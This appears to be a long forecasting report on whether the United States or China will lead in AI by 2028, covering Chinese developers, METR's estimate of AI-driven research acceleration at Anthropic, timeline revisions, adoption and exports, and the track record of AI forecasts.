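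Some shocks would hurt certain developers more than others. A funding crash would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI most, because xAI can draw on SpaceX's money, and Google and Meta on their advertising revenue. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt all five, including Google, whose chips also come from there. A law that slowed the most capable models would hurt whichever company was leading. Fewer events could put Google out of contention than any of the others, though it has led for only 39 days in total.

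### China's deep field

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Besides the five leading Chinese developers, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan all have their own model families. Some Chinese developers have unusual origins, such as DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year supplied nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

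Gul thinks this gives China no single point of failure and more chances to surprise people. The first claim is right, because if Moonshot collapsed tomorrow, Alibaba would be only about a point behind where Moonshot was in September, and hardly any forecasts for 2028 would need to change. OpenRouter shares are weaker evidence, because customers there often choose a model for its price.

Having many developers raises the chance of a breakthrough more if the companies succeed or fail independently. If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of taking the world lead, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. But Chinese developers share a chip shortage, face the same American rules and learn from the same published papers. If their chances rise and fall together, ten developers give little more chance than one. They also have to divide the country's chips among them, which lowers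 each company's odds.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of developers could matter. Suppose that each developer's yearly gain varies independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points, a little less than the spread among the five American companies. If all the developers started level, the best of ten would then beat the average by about 6.2 points, the best of three by 3.4 and the best of two by 2.3.

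Only three Chinese companies were close to the country's own frontier in September: Moonshot with 157.3, Alibaba with 156.4 and DeepSeek with 155.2. Three Chinese developers competing with two American ones would thus gain about 1 point in a year from their greater number. Ten would gain about 4 points, a third of the 12-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2. Having several strong developers makes it likely that China will still have a strong follower in 2028, but adds only a little to the chance that a Chinese developer leads.

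Gul also suggests that it may be a mistake to watch for one Chinese company to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI, because different companies could each win in a different field, as ByteDance has nearly done with video. That could well happen, but it would leave the ECI's leader unchanged, since a model needs to be good at many things to score highly on the index.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

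METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

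METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The data included models that Anthropic had never released, which METR did not test itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date most Anthropic employees got access.

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports from METR's chart that the AECI was rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. By this measure, Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

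The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have scored below their actual ability, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, which would explain the difference. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" as their overall judgement and said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

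Public scores point the same way. Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 24 a year up to Fable 5.2, which is also 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI's gained about 15 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 Pro, then about 21 a year up to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 1.4 times as fast. Each ratio is based on three models, so the decimals mean little. But OpenAI has clearly sped up as well, and who leads depends on the difference between the two companies.

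### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and thought that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause.

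For now AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that it could not yet make major contributions to the core parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that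 a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic has mixed motives for reporting fast progress, which appeals to investors and supports Amodei's case for pacing but also brings the company closer to a limit in its own safety policy. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So, if anything, the public statement made the speed-up sound smaller. This makes it less likely that the 1.9 is a sales pitch, but it isn't evidence about the 80%.

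Staff polls gave a far larger number. Asked on Slack how much the best internal model sped up their own work, employees answered about 12 times on average in October. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could fit with models that improve only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
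2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips grows as before, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the required increase might be about tenfold.

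Tenfold is close to the staff's answer, but the agreement is weak evidence, because the poll counted emoji votes on Slack and the calculation would also have fitted a result of 5 or 20. METR's Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day, which is about eight times the earlier level. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that the code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Anthropic itself writes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

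It therefore seems likely that Anthropic's overall pace has increased by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and AI probably caused a good part of the increase. The increase surprised even specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

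*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the *AI 2027* team (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), responded to METR's findings within five days. It estimates from them that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old one, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase to AI. *AI 2027* projected that pace for about April 2027, so reality would be five months ahead of the scenario.

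They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

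| Method | Central date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a pace of 1.7 today | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research judgement, meaning skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
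| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The five methods mostly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all of them rely on data from one company and several start from the same METR estimate. If METR's 80% figure is wrong, most of the predicted dates will shift in the same direction. When the group also required its full model to match a slower pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

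The size of the change is another reason for care. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave central dates of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029, respectively, for an easier goal, an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They judged that the world was moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold pace by November. Such an unlikely result means that either the model or the measurement is badly wrong, and the group is still working out where its model failed. The group also campaigns for a pause, which gives it some reason to stress urgency, but it was already doing so when it published the slower August forecast.

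A forecaster could reasonably treat the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027 as a serious possibility, and 2028 or later as about as likely. Neither date is enough to predict which company will lead, because that depends as much on the followers' speed as on the leader's.

### When the leader moves faster

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and both have been improving at the usual 14 ECI points a year, so the gap is 7 points. The leader then speeds up to 1.7 times the old pace, and the follower does not.

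After a year the leader has made 20.4 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 12. With the original six months added, the follower is 14.4 months short of the leader's level. The leader itself covered that distance at the higher speed, so it stood where the follower is now only about 8.5 months ago. For a starting lead of *L* months, a leader's speed of *s* and a period of *T* months, the two gaps are:

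forward-looking gap = *L* + (*s* − 1) × *T*

backward-looking gap = forward-looking gap ÷ *s*

The second formula holds once the follower has passed the leader's starting level, which takes six months here. Somebody who tracked only the backward-looking gap would see it grow from 6 months to 8.5 and might conclude that little had changed, though the time needed to catch up had more than doubled. After two years, the catch-up time would be 22.8 months and the backward-looking gap 13.4. If the follower were the best Chinese developer, the contest would count as a wide American lead under the sorting rule after about 21 months, or in September 2028 if the period began now.

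Everything depends on the assumption that the follower stands still at the old pace. The table shows the position after one year if it does not:

| The follower | Gap in ECI points | Forward-looking gap | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old pace | 16.8 | 14.4 months | 8.5 months |
| Speeds up to 1.4 times at once | 11.2 | 6.9 months | 5.6 months |
| Speeds up to 1.7 times after six months | 11.9 | 6 months | 6 months |
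| Speeds up to 1.7 times at once | 7.0 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

If a follower immediately speeds up as much as the leader, its lag in months falls by almost half, although the gap in points stays the same. A follower that speeds up to 1.4 times its earlier pace, as OpenAI seems to have done, ends the year with about the same lag in months as it had at the start.

Anyone who predicts a lasting lead must therefore explain why rivals would fail to speed up. The usual explanation is that the leader keeps its best models to itself. Anthropic's staff can use a model months before outsiders see it, and a company that expects its next model to do most of its research has less reason to sell that model to competitors. The leader can also run far more copies than any customer could afford. If progress compounds, as Cotra thinks it could, a few months of exclusive use might be worth more in 2027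 than a year was in 2024.

### What works against a lasting lead

This case looks weak between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also has frontier models, unreleased models and a stated plan for an automated researcher by March 2028. To pull away, Anthropic would have to automate research better than OpenAI as well as sooner. Anthropic may be better at it, since it gained 6 points more than OpenAI in the year to September. But it started that year almost 6 points behind, so part of the gain may have been ordinary catching up.

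Diminishing returns would slow every developer, starting with the leader, because followers can copy solutions that the leader has to discover. Cotra's calculation implies that AI has to keep multiplying researchers' labour just to keep the pace of progress doubled. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

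Automating AI research could change the ranking of the companies by making compute matter more than it does today. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments are equally important. In this model, a laboratory with human researchers and four times the chips for experiments makes discoveries twice as fast. Once AI systems do the research, they need chips too, so four times the chips provides four times the researchers as well as four times the experiments, and the laboratory works four times as fast. This should favour Google and xAI if their models come close enough to the best, and would be bad for China. If, as Parrack estimates, a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, its advantage in research speed would rise from 1.9 times to 3.5. Chinese companies would suffer most because the country's chips are spread over so many of them.

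Methods also leak to rivals. Anthropic defended its redactions by arguing that the details would help competitors. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps its weights. A thief would still need chips to use the recipe, but another American company that learned it from a new employee would already have the chips.

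Safety rules could slow the leader before its rivals. In the papers for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks it has already met it. Earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had said it would slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. By November it was delaying its next model anyway. Six weeks of progress at the faster pace is about 2.7 ECI points, most of the margin between a lead and a tie.

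By contrast, if a law restricted the release of the strongest models, the leader could keep using them for research while the public ranking showed a close contest. The two 2028 questions about which country leads in released models and which leads in all models might then have different answers. A forecaster who looked only at public scores would be late to notice the lead.

### Telling a lasting lead from a good release

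A new flagship model nearly always makes its developer look further ahead than it is, because competitors are still training their next models. The comparison is fair only once the main rivals have each released a new flagship too. If the best model were still 7 points ahead of the second-best developer's then, and the gap grew with the next round of releases, a lasting lead would be the best explanation. Seven points is half a year of progress at the old pace, and slightly more than o1-mini's lead in 2024, which faded within seven months.

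Evidence from inside the companies would help more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give several outside organisations access like that of its own risk assessors, and to keep reporting how much of its research is done by AI. The same measurement is missing for OpenAI and Google. If METR found that both had sped up about as much as Anthropic, the argument for a runaway leader would be much weaker, however fast all three were moving. If only Anthropic had doubled its pace, it could hold the top score through 2027, longer than the 352 days OpenAI held it with GPT-4.

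## Weighing adoption and exports as another route to dominance

The country with the best model in 2028 may not gain the most from AI. JPMorganChase argues that in most uses, a model that is 90% as capable and much cheaper will beat a frontier model that fewer customers can afford. On this view, China could stay five months behind and still gain the most by using AI in more factories, offices and public services and selling it to more of the world.

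How far wider adoption can make up for a weaker model depends on how much better the best model is. Suppose a country's gain from AI, relative to the size of its economy, is the share of its work that uses AI multiplied by what AI adds to that work. If Chinese models add 90% as much as American ones, China can gain as much by using AI for a share of its work only 11% larger than the American share. If American models add three times as much, China needs three times the American share, which is impossible once Americans use AI for more than a third of their work.

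### How wide use could build on itself

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes two feedback loops. In the first, a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, other companies adapt the model, and everyone learns from the results. For example, ByteDance adapted an Alibaba model to caption videos, and in late 2025 its version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

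In the second loop, a manufacturer trains a small model on pictures from its own production line, uses it to inspect products, and collects new pictures to train the next version. One factory in Guangdong cut its equipment repair rate by 20% this way and saved about $140,000 a year. Models like this need few advanced chips, so export controls barely affect them.

The second loop will probably help Chinese factories more than Chinese frontier models. A better factory inspection model doesn't improve a frontier model such as Kimi unless the factory shares its data, and China's data security law limits some kinds of sharing. Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

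An advantage in exports could last longer than a lead in models if customers find it hard to switch suppliers. A company that builds on one country's chips and cloud services has to rewrite software and move its data to switch. For now this favours the United States, because American companies run the leading cloud platforms. Open-weight models tie customers to a supplier much less, since a company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on a rented American server can replace it with another open model fairly easily.

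Chinese-built data centres abroad would create a stronger tie, but China is short of chips even for its own use. According to Anthropic, China can export its older chips if Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent enough American ones for their own needs. Looser American chip controls could therefore help China sell AI abroad as well as train better models.

### Cheap models and open-weight market share

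In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The saving per task may be smaller, because some Chinese models use more tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, used 1.7 times the median for comparable models. If K2.5 used 1.7 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 would cost 2.4 times as much per task, rather than four times.

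Price matters even to rich companies. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and Salesforce now limits how many tokens its staff can use each month, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

Estimates of China's share of AI use vary widely. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Hugging Face (2026) published a figure for its whole site. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (ARY News) covers a study by OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers choose.

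| Measure | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| All downloads from Hugging Face in a year | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New adaptations of open models, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| OpenRouter tokens, top ten open models only, January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
| OpenRouter tokens, all models, 2025 average | 13% | ARY News |
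| Research papers on language models that rely on one model family | About 27% | Calculated from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

The two OpenRouter figures differ so much mainly because closed models, most of them American, handled most of the traffic in 2025. The 13% figure is also out of date, since Xiaomi alone later reached nearly a fifth. But free offers can distort OpenRouter's figures, as Dataconomy notes about MiniMax's M2.5.

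China's lead in downloads depends heavily on one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models account for 82% of the Chinese total, mostly through small models, which automated software tests can download repeatedly. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super have done exceptionally well for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 have done poorly. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, so a large Chinese lead supports his case, but this finding about large models weakens it. Alibaba already keeps its flagship closed, and China's download lead could shrink quickly if the company stopped publishing small models too.

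Chinese developers also earn less from wide use than their usage shares suggest. At the January prices, a Chinese developer that sold as many tokens as an American one would earn a quarter as much, and nothing from customers who ran its model on their own machines. American developers are well ahead on revenue, which was still growing at least threefold a year at both Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026. JPMorganChase thinks the need for revenue is one reason some Chinese developers are closing their best models.

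### AI+ and use at home

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, launched AI+, a policy that sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Officials also subsidise companies' use of models. A year later the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI and that the country had over 30,000 "basic-level" smart factories. These figures come from a state body reporting on a state policy, and a factory with one AI camera may count the same as one with a fully automated line.

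According to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI by December 2025. That share had more than doubled in a year. China Innovation Watch compares it with an American survey, which found that 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI, and concludes that China is behind.

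That comparison is unfair to China, because the Chinese figure includes children and pensioners. If four-fifths of Chinese users are of working age, and working-age people make up about two-thirds of the population, then about 51% of working-age people in China are users, and the two countries are nearly level. Most Chinese users mainly ask questions, and only 10.8% generate code, so the number of users is a poor guide to economic value.

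Businesses have had trouble turning AI use into profit. PwC's *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), based on a survey of 1,217 companies worldwide, found that heavy use had not yet brought many of them measurable returns. PwC sells advice on this problem, but Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point in March 2026, when he said that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show in American productivity.

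Robots are China's clearest advantage. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, while American factories installed about 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But China also has far more factory workers, and relative to its workforce it still has fewer robots than the United States and only about a seventh as many as South Korea, according to figures in The Robot Report.

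Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so these numbers mainly measure how many machines AI could one day control. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes how China's new five-year plan directs AI research towards robots. If general-purpose robot control becomes reliable by 2028, China will have more places to use it than any other country. Chinese manufacturers already supply 55% of the robots installed in China.

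### The American export programme

The US government is also trying to win customers abroad. Its American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI) offers foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The programme had drawn 78 applications by July, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages. Their sellers get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance.

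In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might only approve deals companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce has one of the 33 packages, and its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A new Salesforce contract would therefore be weak evidence that the programme had won a customer from China. Deals for new data centres would be stronger evidence. In late November, the United States agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

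American chip controls work against the export packages. Three days after the Commerce Department named the packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on Chinese access to overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which favours American-run data centres in these countries. A government that wants its own companies to run the data centres now has more reason to consider a Chinese supplier, if one has chips to sell.

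### Would a large enough lead outweigh adoption?

Anthropic argues that capability matters most, and hacking is the best test of that claim. An attacker needs only one model that can find flaws nobody else knows about, however many people use weaker models. After Anthropic gave Firefox's developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in this argument, but joint British and American tests also put China's Kimi K3 far behind a leading American model in cyber skills.

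Even a short lead could matter in cyberattacks, because an attacker can break into a network in a few weeks and stay there for years. Defence depends much more on adoption. A browser fix protects only the people who install it, so a country with the best model would remain exposed if its hospitals and power companies were slow to install fixes.

Supporters of the adoption view reply that most economic value comes from ordinary use, but nobody knows how much ordinary use is worth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. It also cites Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year, which would compound to almost 20% over the same period. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, and Acemoglu was judging older models,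 but the gap is still very large. If Acemoglu is closer to the truth, leading in adoption would be worth little by 2028.

With a lag of about five months, economic gains probably depend more on adoption than on model quality, because the follower's models can do most of the same work. That would change if the leader automated AI research and its rivals did not. The leader's models might then do valuable work that no other country's could, and wider use of weaker models would not make up for it.

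### Countries without a frontier model

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that using AI well is fairly independent of developing it. In a Microsoft study of the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which had both invested heavily in fast internet and digital training, had some of the highest rates of generative AI use in the world, while the United States came 24th. Microsoft sells AI worldwide and benefits from encouraging its use, but that gives it no obvious reason to rank the United States so low.

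Other countries can profit by supplying inputs that everyone needs. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan makes silicon wafers and specialised chemicals. Their companies can earn a lot whichever developer leads, though export controls limit what some of them can sell to China.

Small countries can also combine American cloud services with Chinese open-weight models, and so benefit from the competition between the United States and China. Their main risk is losing access. The Emirates and Qatar need American permission to import chips, and a country that ran everything on foreign systems would have little protection if the supplier's government withdrew access.

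### What to track, and when to ask a separate question

The thresholds below are judgements for the end of 2027.

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Favours China | Favours the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of all OpenRouter tokens | 13% in 2025, higher since | Above half, without free offers | Below a quarter |
| Chinese developers' revenue outside China | Little public data | A quarter of American developers' foreign revenue | Less than a tenth |
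| Chinese flagships | Kimi K3.1 Pro open, Qwen4-Max closed | Most stay open | Most are closed |
| US export packages | 33 named | Few lead to new data centres | New data centres open in countries that Chinese suppliers were courting |
| Chinese AI chips abroad | Too few chips for China's own needs | Large Huawei data centres open abroad | Huawei still cannot meet demand at home |
| AI in larger Chinese manufacturers | Over 30% | Above half, with faster productivity growth | Use rises but productivity does not |

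A forecaster should treat adoption as a separate question whenever the forecast will inform a decision that depends on sales, economic growth or technical standards. An Indonesian ministry choosing a supplier needs to know whose systems its neighbours will be using in 2028, and would learn little from knowing which model will be best. Someone worried about cyberattacks or automated AI research can mostly rely on a forecast of who will have the best model.

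The adoption question also needs its own measure, because American developers could earn more revenue while Chinese models process more tokens. A workable question is "Which country's developers will earn more in 2028 from AI customers outside the United States and China?", resolved using published accounts where they exist. Because better models attract customers, the adoption forecast depends on the forecast of who has the best models. The forecaster should therefore estimate adoption twice, once assuming a close contest over models and once assuming a wide American lead.

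## Turning the evidence into probabilities

Forecasters have to turn chip counts, release dates and estimates of research speed into a probability, such as a 10% chance that China leads at the end of 2028. Few people asked that exact question before 2023, so nobody has a long record of answering it. But many people have forecast how fast AI would improve and how close China would get, and some of their mistakes keep recurring.

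### How good AI forecasts have been

Most forecasters of the past two years expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI researchers did better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they promised something within six months, it tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

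The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

The errors look smaller and less one-sided in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which grades the median answers to a survey about benchmarks. The table combines those answers with some of the forecasts that Todd scored:

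| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Survey: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Survey: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Survey: 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | Survey: 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
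| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd admits to forecasting too low because of two mistakes. First, Todd often settled halfway between the new trend and the old one, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Second, Todd misread percentages. On most benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a high one than it looks. A finding that people underestimate AI suits Todd's March 2025 argument that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, but the forecasts and results are public and can be checked.

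If every developer improves twice as fast as expected, their order stays the same, so a general underestimate of speed matters less for forecasting who leads. Overconfidence is a bigger problem, because the question of who will lead in 2028 is mostly about unlikely events. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% confidence intervals on AI in 2027, which are ranges that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. People could give ranges as wide as 0% to 100%, but on a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

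Even careful forecasters revise a lot. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by December the best model would manage about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time managed five-hour tasks. Within weeks, the next one, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an estimated 12 hours. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so some of the surprise may have been measurement error.

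### Two scenarios, graded

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 58% to 84% depending on the averaging method. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. The scenario overestimated progress in software repair, predicting a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

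Kokotajlo's dates have moved further than the grades. At the start of 2026, the central date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered the level of capability required for full automation. By August it was November 2027, a shift of two years in less than eight months. Because the revisions all went in the same direction, Kokotajlo should probably have made a bigger change sooner.

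The August forecasts also show how much people can disagree when they have the same data. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic led the whole group to move its dates earlier.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had a mixed record after two years. Three of its eight main predictions were on track: models that outperform college graduates at much knowledge work, steady gains in computing power and algorithms, and enormous investment. Its predictions that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and that the US government would run a project to build such systems were still open. Two other predictions concerned later years.

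The remaining prediction, which matters most for leadership, was wrong. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade and secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting advantage, and he wanted laboratories to lock down their secrets so that rivals could not follow. The best models are still closed, but Chinese developers have followed with open models a few months behind the frontier.

### Misjudging China in both directions

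Several people in AI safety made the same mistake more bluntly. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects their statements. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI, had seen "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another writer had said that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete with the United States on artificial general intelligence.

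Some of the people in the collection deny that they were wrong. Leahy replied that the remark was two years old and described the race as it stood then. A writer who posts as garrison had only pointed out that a 793-page report offered no evidence for its claim that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence. This is a fair defence, since someone can be right about what the Chinese government wants and wrong about what Chinese companies can build. Nobody had to concede, because the two sides never agreed on what would settle the matter.

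The post's author then made the opposite mistake, writing in the comments that China had "obviously caught up". No Chinese model had led the ECI, and none has since. RAND's prediction that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 was also premature, as was Ryan Fedasiuk's remark in July 2026 that the lag had shrunk to weeks. People tend to describe China as either out of the contest or about to win it, but the measured lag has stayed between four and 14 months.

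Loose wording can also allow a doubtful forecast to be counted as a success. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual survey by investors, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. Before grading the forecast, State of AI said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". In July 2026 Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development board, which is a narrow subtask. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still counted the forecast as a hit, but conceded that the lead was neither overall nor sustained.

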